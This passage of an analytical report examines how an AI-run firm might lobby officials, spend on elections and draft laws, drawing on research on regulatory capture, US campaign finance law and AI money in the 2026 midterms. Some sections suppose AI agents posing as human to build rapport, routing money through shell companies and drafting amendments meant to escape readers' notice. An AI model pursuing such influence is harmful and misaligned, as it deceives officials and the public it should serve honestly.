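Personal ties can also affect officials who are not consciously doing anyone a favor. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed two rules that would free those banks from many state laws. It received more than 2,700 comment letters, and the great majority of those that were not form letters opposed the rules. The agency made some changes but kept the central provision. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) offers cultural capture as an explanation for why financial regulators so often sided with banks in such disputes. It argues that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to and meet socially. This can happen without corruption, and even when the banks do not have the better arguments.

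Kwak supports the idea of cultural capture with laboratory and field experiments, most of which did not involve regulators. Officials can nearly always give a respectable reason for their decisions, and many regulators sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that regulatory decisions have too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of cultural capture. It is therefore a plausible account of how influence works, but much less certain than the finding that lobbyists lose revenue when a senator they are connected to leaves office.

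People favor their own group even when the group means very little. When experimenters sort strangers into groups at random, or by some trivial trait, participants trust members of their own group more and give them more money. Officers in a Swiss military training program trusted people from their own platoon more, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In banking, the same people often worked as regulators and lobbyists at different stages of their careers. Kwak tells of a bank executive who mistook a banking agency employee for a consumer regulator and was told, "No, I'm one of you."

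An AI agent did not attend an official's law school or work at her former agency. But identity also includes how officials see their own work. Kwak suggests that a regulator who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will be more receptive to arguments that fit that view. An agent that had read all her speeches could frame every request in those terms, and so appeal to an identity it does not share.

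Status works differently, because people defer to it even when it is irrelevant to the question. In one experiment, researchers called some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia scores but in effect at random, and other players then offered them more money in a bargaining game. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of Nobel laureates. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to weigh an old rule that everyone knew was crude against a theory that famous economists supported.

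An AI agent could plausibly acquire technical status, especially among officials who already rely on AI for analysis. Social status would be harder to acquire. Sanford Weill, who created Citigroup, gave several hundred million dollars to Cornell, which named its medical school after him. He also chaired the board of Carnegie Hall. An AI-run firm could make the same gifts, but it would need a person to sit on the board and get to know the other donors.

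Relationships are the hardest to automate because they depend on people caring what another person thinks. In a study of supermarket cashiers, cashiers worked faster when productive colleagues stood behind them, but not if their shifts rarely overlapped. They seem to have cared about the opinion of people they would see again. An AI agent could follow an official's decisions more closely than any lobbyist and contact the official every week for years, but most officials would probably not be embarrassed to disappoint a program. Officials also have limited time for meetings, however persistent the agent is. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the US derivatives regulator, said that his agency had held 475 meetings in five months and that probably more than 90% were with large institutions or corporations.

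### Whether an official could work with an agent directly

Some working relationships don't depend on friendship. Officials need quick and accurate answers, and an agent that provided them at any hour, remembered every earlier exchange and admitted its mistakes could become a source they consult routinely. The finding that politicians listen to specialists from the other party suggests that being useful can partly make up for a lack of affinity. Luna's success in hiring staff despite some applicants' unease suggests the same.

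In a 2026 study, Kleinert and colleagues found that AI could create a stronger feeling of closeness than human partners in emotionally engaging conversations, but only when participants believed they were talking to a person. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which more than 6,000 people received AI-written replies about emotional situations. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they were labelled as human-written. An AI agent may therefore have the conversational skill to build rapport but lose much of the benefit by disclosing that it is an AI. Hiding this would be a poor strategy for a firm that must deal with the same agency for years.

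These experiments provide little evidence about officials. Participants discussed personal matters, often briefly, with a partner that was not trying to get anything from them. A regulator would know that the agent represented a company with money at stake, and might have to defend the relationship to a superior, a journalist or a court. No one seems to have studied whether officials form lasting working relationships with companies' AI agents, or whether such relationships change their decisions.

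Officials also have a practical reason to be guarded with AI agents. The most valuable thing a lobbyist learns in a meeting is often something the official would not put in writing, such as which objections are serious and which are for show. A human lobbyist can repeat a confidence too, but an AI-run firm's logs would discourage such candor, just as they would make an official wary of the firm's job offer. Agents may therefore do better with routine questions, where neither side minds a record, than with private negotiation.

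For sensitive matters, an AI-run firm will probably have to hire a connected lobbyist and have its own AI agents do the preparation. The lobbyist must then decide whether to vouch for a client whose claims come from a program. Bertrand and colleagues cite theoretical work in which lobbyists earn their fees partly by checking what clients tell them, because their own credibility depends on it. A careful lobbyist would have reason to check an AI-run client's claims especially closely, or to charge more for the risk.

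## Campaign contributions and independent spending

An AI-run firm can spend money on elections even if it has no connections in government. In the United States, the legal limits on this spending depend mainly on who receives the money.

### What federal law allows a company

The eCFR's *Corporate and Labor Organization Activity*, the federal rules on election spending by companies and unions, bars corporations from giving money to candidates for federal office. The ban covers "any corporation whatever", so it applies no matter who or what manages the company.

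A corporation may, however, make independent expenditures, which pay for election advocacy that is not coordinated with a candidate. The Supreme Court lifted the ban on these in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, an appeals court removed the limit on contributions to political action committees (PACs) that make only independent expenditures, now known as super PACs. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these laws, never rewrote its rule to match. The eCFR still contains the prohibition on corporate contributions to these PACs, followed by a note that companies may make them anyway. Reported spending by outside groups rose from $144 million in 2008 to $4.21 billion in 2024 (Moore 2026, *Testimony Presented Before the Minnesota House Commerce Finance and Policy Committee*).

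With little help, an AI agent could buy advertising itself or send money to a super PAC that already employs strategists. The main legal danger is coordination with a candidate, which can turn an independent expenditure into an illegal contribution. If the firm's agent exchanged plans with an agent working for the candidate, the exchange could break the law even if no person on either side had read the emails. Federal contractors may not give even to super PACs, so an AI-run firm that sells to the federal government would lose that option.

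### Raising money for a company PAC

A company that wants to support federal candidates directly must set up its own PAC. It may pay the PAC's running costs and control its choices, but the money for candidates must come from voluntary contributions from individuals. The company may freely ask only its "restricted class", which the eCFR defines as its stockholders, its executive or administrative personnel, and the families of both. Executive and administrative personnel are salaried "individuals" with managerial, professional or similar duties, so an AI agent doesn't qualify. Outside consultants don't either, so the firm could not ask its hired lobbyist to contribute to its PAC.

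That leaves the owners and their families as the people the firm's PAC may solicit. Holtzman Vogel's *PAC Compliance Overview* also includes board members who receive directors' fees, so a firm could enlarge the group by paying more people to sit on its board. The firm could not reimburse them for their contributions, because US law forbids contributing in someone else's name.

Suppose an AI-run firm has three owners, and they and their spouses each give its PAC the legal maximum of $5,000 a year. The PAC collects $60,000 over a two-year election cycle. A PAC can usually give a candidate up to $5,000 per election (Ricciardelli 2024), but only after more than 50 people have contributed to it. The firm's PAC would face a lower limit, $3,500 in 2025 and 2026, and could give the maximum to eight candidates for both a primary and a general election. A company with 2,000 salaried managers who each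 gave $200 a year would collect $800,000 in the same period. An AI-run firm with thousands of stockholders could raise more, since an agent could write to each of them personally, but they would still have to want to give.

The PAC also needs a treasurer, without whom it may not take in or spend money. Skadden, a law firm that advises company PACs, says one officer is enough, although PACs customarily have at least three. The treasurer signs the PAC's reports to the FEC and can be personally liable for some violations. The statute doesn't say the treasurer must be human, but its drafters clearly had a person in mind, and no one seems to have tried to register an AI agent. A firm would have little reason to try, because specialist companies already supply treasurers for a fee.

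### Foreign nationals and AI agents

Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money on US elections and from taking part in anyone else's decisions about such spending. The FEC's *Foreign nationals* defines a foreign national as an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a foreign government, party, company or similar body. "Individual" ordinarily means a human being, so the more natural reading is that the definition does not cover an AI agent and that the ban applies to the people behind it. An extremely literal reading might make every agent a foreign national, because agents have no citizenship or immigration status.

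A foreign national's involvement may make a contribution illegal even when an American makes the final decision. In 2018 a US subsidiary in the steel group run by Barry Zekelman, a Canadian, gave $1.75 million to a super PAC that supported Donald Trump. The company's managers said they had used their own judgment. Political Law Briefing reports that none of the money seemed to come from abroad, but the FEC still rejected this defense because a foreign national may not take part in the decision at all. The settlement cost nearly $1 million.

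By that standard, a foreign founder who told an AI agent to support friendly candidates would break the law, even if an American approved each payment. The law is less clear if the founder set only a profit target and the agent concluded on its own that election spending was the best way to meet it. A firm might also run on a model that a Chinese company trained. Counting that training as indirect participation would disqualify many agents, and the FEC does not seem to have considered the question.

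When a US subsidiary of a foreign company sets up a PAC, the FEC requires US citizens or permanent residents to make all decisions about running it. An AI agent is neither, so a foreign-owned firm would need people to make decisions that an American-owned firm could perhaps leave to its agent.

### Whether *Citizens United* protects an AI-run firm

The Supreme Court gave more than one reason for protecting corporate political speech, and not all of them apply to a company without human managers. One was that a corporation is an association of citizens, who keep their right to speak when they organize as a company. Moore, a former FEC lawyer now at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reads the decision as protecting those citizens' combined rights and giving the corporation no right of its own.

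This reasoning would probably protect an AI-run firm with human owners. Shareholders of ordinary companies rarely choose the companies' political messages, and the Court did not require them to. The Court said that shareholders who objected to political spending could correct it through the company's own procedures, but this safeguard is weaker if an AI agent spends the money before the owners hear of it. The association argument does not apply to a firm with no human owners or members.

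The Court's other main reason was the interest of listeners. Voters may learn something from a political message whoever produced it, so the government should not decide which speakers they may hear. Because this argument doesn't depend on what the speaker is, it extends quite easily to speech by AI, as the law professors Toni Massaro and Helen Norton show in *Siri-ously?* (2016), and it would protect even the firm with no owners.

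Michael Siebecker, another law professor, thinks this is a reason to reconsider corporate speech rights. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Chat GPT and Corporate Political Speech* (2023), he questions whether corporations should hold constitutional rights if AI could own and operate them without human oversight, and argues that giving such companies the same political speech rights as people is incompatible with human sovereignty. A speaker in Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* similarly argues from history that the First Amendment covers only natural people, even though machines can inform listeners.

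The law on foreign nationals offers some support for Siebecker's conclusion. American voters might learn something from a foreigner's campaign ad, yet in *Bluman v. FEC* a federal court upheld the ban on foreign spending, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 2012. Listeners' interests therefore don't always prevail. But the court relied on the government's power to keep people outside the political community from influencing elections. An American who owns an AI-run firm belongs to that community and could argue that the agent is only a tool for spending the owner's money. That argument seems strong when the owner approves the spending and much weaker when the owner doesn't know about it.

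In *Democracy, Discourse, and the Artificially Intelligent Corporation*, Siebecker (2024) proposes a remedy within company law. He would interpret directors' duties in light of discourse theory, an account of democracy based on open discussion, so that companies had to keep their practices in line with what shareholders and other affected people want. This could help when shareholders disagree with managers. It would help less with an AI-run firm whose only owner approves of the spending, unless courts gave the other affected people a real say.

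### Withholding the power to spend

Some states are considering a way around *Citizens United* that does not depend on who makes a company's decisions. Minnesota's HF 3419 would stop granting corporations the power to spend on politics. Moore, who testified for the bill before a state House committee on March 12, 2026, explains that the Supreme Court has ruled on corporations' *rights*, while the states decide which *powers* corporations have. In his analogy, people could not fly by flapping their arms even if a court declared that they had a right to.

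The theory rests on Chief Justice John Marshall's 1819 statement that a corporation has only the properties that its charter gives it. States once chartered companies individually and gave them narrow powers, but for more than a century states have let companies do almost anything lawful. Under HF 3419, a company's political spending would be void because the company never had the power to do it. The bill exempts news organizations and political committees, and includes a clause to stop courts from reviving the previous, broader powers. Organizers in Montana drafted a constitutional initiative on the same theory for the 2026 ballot, and Hawaii has considered a similar bill.

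The main objection is that this is a ban under another name. In *Citizens United* the Court rejected the argument that states could require companies to give up speech in return for the advantages of incorporation, such as limited liability. Moore answers that a company cannot forfeit a power it never received. A court that looked at the law's purpose might not accept this, particularly if the state left companies free to spend on almost everything else.

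A state could also apply the theory only to AI-run firms. If Delaware allowed AI agents to manage companies, as its draft bill proposes, it could deny those companies the power to spend money on politics. This would be easier to defend as part of a new legal form than as a restriction on existing companies. However, the owners could still spend their own money, and much of the AI industry's election money in 2026 came from company owners.

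### What the money buys

The best evidence that contributions buy access comes from a field experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group emailed 191 congressional offices to request meetings with its local members. The researchers randomly assigned whether each email described the attendees as constituents or as campaign donors. A member of Congress or chief of staff took part in a meeting at 2.4% of the offices told to expect constituents and 12.5% of those told to expect donors.

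Access to legislators does not guarantee a change in policy. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In about three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to push votes away from the donor's position. In their own analysis, legislators' votes depended almost entirely on their beliefs, their party and their voters' preferences. Companies give to legislators who already agree with them, which makes contributions look more powerful than they are. Few company PACs gave the legal maximum, which would be strange if contributions reliably bought valuable votes.

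These findings are compatible, since a meeting may lead a legislator to change a clause that never gets a separate vote, or to write to an agency. Most regulators do not run for office, so campaign money usually has to influence them through the legislators who control their budgets and supervise their work. An AI-run firm would also have a practical problem using this route, because the donors in the experiment were people who could attend the meeting.

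Independent spending tries to persuade voters, and its effects are often small. In a 2018 review, Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact and advertising had an average persuasive effect of about zero in US general elections. Persuasion was more plausible in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels. One of the rare exceptions in general elections occurred when campaigns opposed a candidate with unusually unpopular positions and worked unusually hard to identify persuadable voters. AI could make identifying those voters much cheaper.

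Such spending can also influence legislators it doesn't target. If a super PAC helps to defeat one critic of an industry, other legislators may decide to keep quiet. An AI-run firm could make this threat more convincingly than it could promise an official a job, because super PACs must report their cash balances to the FEC, which publishes them. The threat becomes less convincing if the targeted legislator wins.

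### The AI industry's spending in 2026

A young industry spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. People at human-run companies and investment firms decided how to spend the money, so the results are better evidence of the money's value than of how well an AI agent would spend it.

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. About $50 million of it benefited Democrats and $29 million Republicans. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national set of rules in place of state laws. It and its affiliates announced that they had raised more than $140 million, Axios reported in April in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen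 and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Meta funded its own super PACs for state races and had committed $65 million by February, according to The New York Times.

The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not be used on elections. Even with that condition, the gift could free other money for campaigns, though it is unclear whether it did.

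The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of this was spent for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law and was running in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Stan estimates that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so defeating a critic did not clearly gain Leading the Future an ally. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying afterwards that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

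The networks mostly avoided close races in the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race went to support the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate election. Estimates of the AI money behind her range from nearly $4.1 million (White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*) to $4.8 million (Stan). Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

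This does not show that the money hurt her. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were "AI boosters" on its scorecard. But Democrats did well across the country, and the figure means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. AI may also have decided few votes. In a poll of more than 6,000 people that Fortune (2026) described in June, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues.

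Super PACs' own success rates are no more informative. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network and the model for Leading the Future, backed the winner in 86 of 93 races by its own count. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million backed losers. Fairshake still had a reason to spend on safe races, since small gifts to likely winners can reward allies or earn their goodwill.

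Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that researchers found, in a library of more than 175 ads for federal and state candidates, that most of the AI networks' ads did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune described one ad from Leading the Future's Republican arm that promoted a House candidate in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Its closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment and China. An AI-run firm could likewise pay for ads about immigration or taxes without drawing attention to what it wanted from the winner.

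The race for Delaware attorney general is closer to regulatory capture, because the winner enforces the law against companies directly. *AI money floods into Delaware’s race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that the Statehouse Fund received $525,000 from Public First Action and launched a $500,000 campaign for the incumbent, Kathleen Jennings, before the Democratic primary. Her own campaign had spent or saved about $475,000 since the start of the year. Her main challenger, Dwayne Bensing, had spent $45,000 and had $80,000 left. The ads praised her lawsuits against the Trump administration and did not appear to mention AI.

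Jennings had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company the year before, and Bensing accused her of "cozying up" to companies she should regulate. Her campaign replied that the Statehouse Fund was a pro-regulation group. Supporting a candidate who favors stricter rules is capture only if those rules serve the industry at the public's expense, which no one has shown here. But in a small state, one donor could match an incumbent regulator's whole campaign with less than a tenth of what Leading the Future spent against Bores.

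### Which steps an agent could take over

An AI agent could do most of the planning behind this spending. It could read legislators' votes and committee assignments, combine them with polls and spending reports, and estimate where another $100,000 would matter most. It could also write and test hundreds of versions of an ad, buy the airtime and prepare the FEC reports. Some campaigns in the 2026 midterms ran ads made at least partly with AI.

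An agent could also make the money harder to trace. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules. Creating companies is mostly paperwork, and one operator could have agents run many of them. The law would still require the true donor's name on a contribution, however many companies the money passed through.

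Automating all this work would save little, because most of a campaign budget pays for airtime and other advertising space. Citation Needed lists 239 independent expenditures by Leading the Future's network, worth $37.3 million. If planning each one took 40 hours at $200 an hour, the labor would cost about $1.9 million, or 5% of the spending. The hours and the wage are invented, but even if both were doubled, free labor would not turn a poor firm into a major political spender. Better targeting could be worth more than the saved wages, though rivals can buy the same tools and bid for the same voters' attention.

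Wealth is therefore the main limit on political spending by most AI-run firms. The $100,000 that Andon Labs gave Luna to open a shop would have paid for a fifth of the Statehouse Fund's campaign in Delaware. AI could loosen this limit indirectly by making some of these firms very profitable, but even a rich firm can run out of useful places to spend. Leading the Future finished the midterms with just over $20 million in the bank.

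## Drafting laws and supplying technical information

An AI-run firm with little to spend on elections can still help officials with their work. Legislators and regulators have more to read and write than their staffs can manage, and companies have long supplied them with drafts, analysis and data. Much of this work is cognitive, so an AI agent could do a larger share of it than of in-person lobbying.

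### Lobbying as free staff work

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as a subsidy of free staff work for these allies, rather than as an effort to change minds or buy votes.

"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists help legislators do more about issues they both care about, without changing the legislators' opinions. Influencing a bill takes effort, because someone has to draft amendments, count votes and negotiate with colleagues. A legislator cares about many issues, some more than others, and has too few staff to pursue them all. A lobbyist follows only a few issues, knows them well, and can supply the legislator with an analysis, a speech or a list of wavering colleagues.

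The lobbyist still has to choose allies carefully, because an office can spend the time a lobbyist saves it on other issues. Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time and spends 20 on food labeling. A food company writes a speech that saves the office 10 hours. If the office divides the saved time as it divides the rest, only two hours go to labeling. An office that already spent 60 hours on labeling would put six of the saved hours into it, which makes that office a better target.

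Hall and Deardorff think that most lobbying works more like a matching grant, where the office has to spend its own time to use the help. If the company offers an hour of work for every hour the office spends on labeling, the office's 20 hours produce 40 hours of progress. The office may move staff from other issues to use more of the company's help.

Influence in this model depends on the cost of staff work. To use invented figures, matching 20 hours of work in each of 50 offices at $200 an hour costs $200,000, which is too much for many small companies and nonprofits. If agents could do the same work for $5 an hour, it would cost $5,000. Hall and Deardorff conclude that subsidies favor groups that can afford them, because legislators work hardest on those groups' issues. This can happen even if no legislator does anything improper.

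The subsidy also suits an AI-run firm because neither side has to promise anything, whereas an official has little reason to trust an unspoken job offer from such a firm. Nor does the firm need campaign money, since legislators' offices often seek help from like-minded groups that make no contributions. But the firm does need allies in the legislature. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's position mainly when the legislator has weak views on the issue and a close public vote is coming, which is fairly uncommon.

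Subsidized legislators can also pressure regulators. An agent could draft the questions a friendly legislator asks an agency head at a hearing, or the follow-up letter. The theory explains well whom lobbyists choose to help, but it is a model built to fit known patterns and does not measure how much that help changes policy.

### Wearing out an agency

A legislator can ignore a long technical analysis, but an agency writing a rule has to consider it. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes "information capture", in which a company can gain control over a rule by supplying more technical material than others can read or answer. This requires no bribe or friendship, and it can defeat officials who are determined to resist, even when the company isn't trying to overwhelm anyone.

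Wagner blames US administrative law for encouraging companies and agencies to write too much. Appeals courts limit the length of briefs, but there is no limit on the length of comments on a proposed rule. A company can generally take an objection to court only if it raised that objection during the comment period. Judges tend to disregard vague comments and to fault agencies that leave specific ones unanswered. A careful lawyer therefore raises every plausible objection in detail and attaches documents. The agency cannot predict how strict its judges will be, so it answers almost everything. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically writes more than 100 pages of responses even for a minor rule.

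All this material is hardest on the company's opponents. As the record grows, a public interest group needs more hours from engineers and lawyers, and the dispute becomes harder to explain to the donors who pay for that work. If the group gives up, the agency receives detailed objections backed by the threat of a lawsuit only from the company's side. Agency staff may then concede points they would otherwise have defended, especially near a deadline.

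Some of the most important exchanges between agencies and companies take place before the agency publishes a proposed rule. A court may make an agency repeat the comment process if the final rule differs too much from the proposed one, so agencies try to settle the details early with the companies most likely to object. Agencies generally don't have to record these conversations.

### What happened to 90 air pollution rules

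In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) looked for this imbalance in 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from industrial plants, issued between 1994 and 2009. The EPA had logged many of its early contacts with outside groups, although it did not have to. Law students classified these contacts and the comments that followed, then used the EPA's explanations to judge whether each change weakened or strengthened a rule.

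| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |

The paper's averages imply that industry had about 120 informal contacts for every one by a public interest group, though the paper also gives an inconsistent ratio of at least 170. Industry commented on every rule, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to an average of 13. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

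Rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. This fits Wagner's theory, but weakening changes also rose with the number of comments from public interest groups. Disputed rules may attract more comments and more changes of every kind. The EPA does not usually name the commenter behind a change, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry had wanted every weakening change. They could not tell large changes from small ones, and the students often disagreed when classifying changes that favored public interest groups. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it expected to keep. The study is therefore strong evidence about who took part, but weaker evidence that the volume of comments changed the rules. It does not show whether the changes harmed the public.

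Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied a broader sample in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), with ten rules from each of four agencies. Wagner and colleagues report that businesses submitted over 57% of the comments on those rules and public interest groups submitted 6%, a smaller imbalance than in the air pollution rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this and related work as showing that agencies respond to both the number and content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

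More recent evidence is less clear. Tran and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. Love argues that this lets an agency protect itself in court while keeping the policy it wanted. An AI-run firm that counted how often agencies cited its comments would greatly overestimate its influence.

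### Who brings evidence to AI regulation

If companies were using technical material to dominate AI regulation, we might expect their comments to contain more of it than other people's. Tran and colleagues tested this with comments on 40 AI-related requests from 10 federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing those under two pages, near-identical letters from organized campaigns and a few other categories. They used AI models to help extract every source the comments cited. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for the length of each comment, the organization that wrote it and the request it answered.

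Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Comments of the same length from governments, universities, trade associations and civil society organizations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which cited websites most often. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

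Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments *alone* are a means of information capture. This is a useful correction, but citation counts are an imperfect measure of technical information. A company that describes its own test results without citing anything adds nothing to the count, although regulators may find those results more useful than a dozen articles. The study also left out spreadsheets. Many of the requests had not led to a regulation, so the researchers could not examine whether the evidence affected any rules.

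An AI agent could easily add citations to a firm's comments. But large companies have always been able to afford researchers to do this, and most seem not to have bothered, either because they doubt that citations persuade regulators or because they rely on other ways of influencing them. Cheaper research would therefore help a small AI-run firm match what universities and nonprofits submit, but it might not give the firm much influence.

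### From finding a bill to changing a clause

Before a firm can draft anything, it must know which proposals affect it. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) reports an early test of whether AI could identify them. Nay gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from late 2022, summaries of bills in Congress and companies' descriptions of their business, and asked it whether each bill was relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases. Answering "no" every time would have been right in 70.9%, or only about 20 fewer cases. The previous version of the model scored 52.2%.

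Nay also had the model write letters to the bills' sponsors. On behalf of the drug company Alkermes, it supported a bill that would make Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, negotiate drug prices, a position the company was unlikely to want. Nay then added instructions to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to present them as serving broader aims. In the next letter, the model asked that Medicare take account of what drugmakers spend on research, manufacturing and marketing.

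These results are now mainly of historical interest. In a 2026 study, Tran and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5, to search the web for cited sources that simpler methods had failed to classify. The model gave high-confidence answers in about half of the 2,714 cases, and people classified the rest. The researchers checked 623 of those high-confidence answers and found 620 correct. The task involved reading rather than drafting, but it required the same kind of patient work with regulatory documents. Nay had expected much better results from a model given more data about the bill and the company. An AI-run firm's agent could have the full text of the bill and the firm's accounts, contracts and sales records.

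With those records, an agent could estimate what a single clause would cost. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier consider where this might lead in *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security. They are concerned about microlegislation, the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests. McKay studied 564 amendments that a Senate committee considered in 2009 while preparing the Affordable Care Act, a major health care law. Some lobbyists' comments had turned directly into amendments, and contributions from the lobbyists' groups to senators on the committee raised the amendments' chances of passing.

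Sanders and Schneier divide the work of an AI microlegislator into three steps. First, the system would write many small changes to a bill and estimate whether a human reader would notice what each one does. It would then calculate how much each change would be worth to the client. Finally, it would study the connections among legislators, donors and outside groups to plan how to get the best change adopted. They treat the complete system as hypothetical, though they describe existing tools for every step.

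Cheap drafting matters most for changes that were previously too small to pursue. Suppose an amendment would be worth $500,000 to a firm and has a 1% chance of becoming law, so its expected value is $5,000. If people needed 80 hours at $200 an hour to find and draft it, the work would cost $16,000 and the firm would not bother. If an agent could do it for $100, the firm would have reason to try. The agent could then adapt the amendment for other states by replacing the definitions, section numbers and agency names. Sanders and Schneier expect this scale to matter most in state and local government, where few lobbyists now work across many places at once and election campaigns are cheap enough for one donor to have a lot of influence.

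### Finding a sponsor

A firm cannot introduce its own amendment, however good the draft. A legislator has to agree to introduce it and then spend time and goodwill persuading colleagues to support it. Hall and Deardorff write that lobbyists cannot supply a legislator's constitutional access to the process, contacts, political capital or effort. Sanders and Schneier expect human lobbyists to remain necessary for access. If the firm in the example had to pay a lobbyist $10,000 to find a sponsor, the amendment would again cost more than its expected value.

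An agent could email draft bills to every legislator in the country, but their offices would soon receive thousands of similar offers. They would need a way to choose which drafts to read, and one of the easiest would be to rely on a lobbyist they already know. A legislator also takes a risk by sponsoring text whose full effect is unclear. A 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of data from students' online services appealed to privacy advocates, but Sanders and Schneier say that it was introduced at the behest of Microsoft lobbyists, who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. A sponsor who later learned of such a motive from a reporter might refuse the firm's next draft.

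Agencies are easier for an AI-run firm to approach than legislatures because a comment on a proposed rule needs no sponsor. The firm's agent could write objections, propose replacement text and file everything before the deadline. Officials would still decide whether to adopt the text, and they may not believe the information the firm supplies. But of the steps in this channel, filing comments comes closest to one an AI-run firm could complete without human help.

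### Information that only the firm has

Regulators often want facts they cannot find in public documents, such as how a particular furnace behaves or what a filter costs to run. Wagner and colleagues quote an EPA official who said that without industry's help the agency would be writing "rules that are ridiculous" because its staff did not fully understand what they were regulating. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

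Wagner and colleagues also quote a company official who spent about nine months leading work on a draft regulation. The 300-page draft was based on the company's own design standards and operating practices, and the EPA received it before it had really begun its own process. The official said the draft had "a tremendous impact". An AI agent could probably write such a document in days, but only a company that had run the equipment would know which practices worked.

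The value of drafting by AI therefore depends on the firm's business. An AI-run chemical plant would have years of sensor readings and maintenance records, which its agent could search far faster than human staff could. An AI-run consultancy would have no such records and would have to rely on public or purchased data. If everyone can write a competent technical comment, private measurements become more valuable by comparison. A firm that has them can also choose which to share, and an outsider's agent can't analyze the ones it withholds.

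### When opponents have the same tools

Cheap AI labor is also available to the firm's opponents. Nay suggested that it might make lobbying more affordable for nonprofits and individuals in particular. This matters for information capture, which works partly by making participation too expensive. Suppose a company files 10,000 pages of comments. At 30 pages an hour, a person would need about 333 hours to read them, which would cost roughly $67,000 at $200 an hour. If an agent can do most of the reading for a few hundred dollars, a nonprofit no longer has to give up just because the record is long. The nonprofit could also have an agent check every amendment to a bill for hidden beneficiaries, which would make microlegislation harder to conceal.

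Understaffed agencies would also benefit, to the extent that they adopt their own AI tools. But they would still have to answer significant objections from every side. If the company and its opponents both use agents to find more objections, the agency's workload could grow even though each page takes less time to read. Officials also have to choose among competing arguments and be ready to defend their choice in court.

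Giving public interest groups the same AI tools as companies would help less with the conversations that companies and agencies have before a rule is proposed. Wagner and colleagues suggest that these groups may not know the EPA has started work on a rule, because the agency sends its requests for information to companies. An AI agent can monitor every public record and still miss an unrecorded phone call, and it cannot replace the plant data that companies hold.

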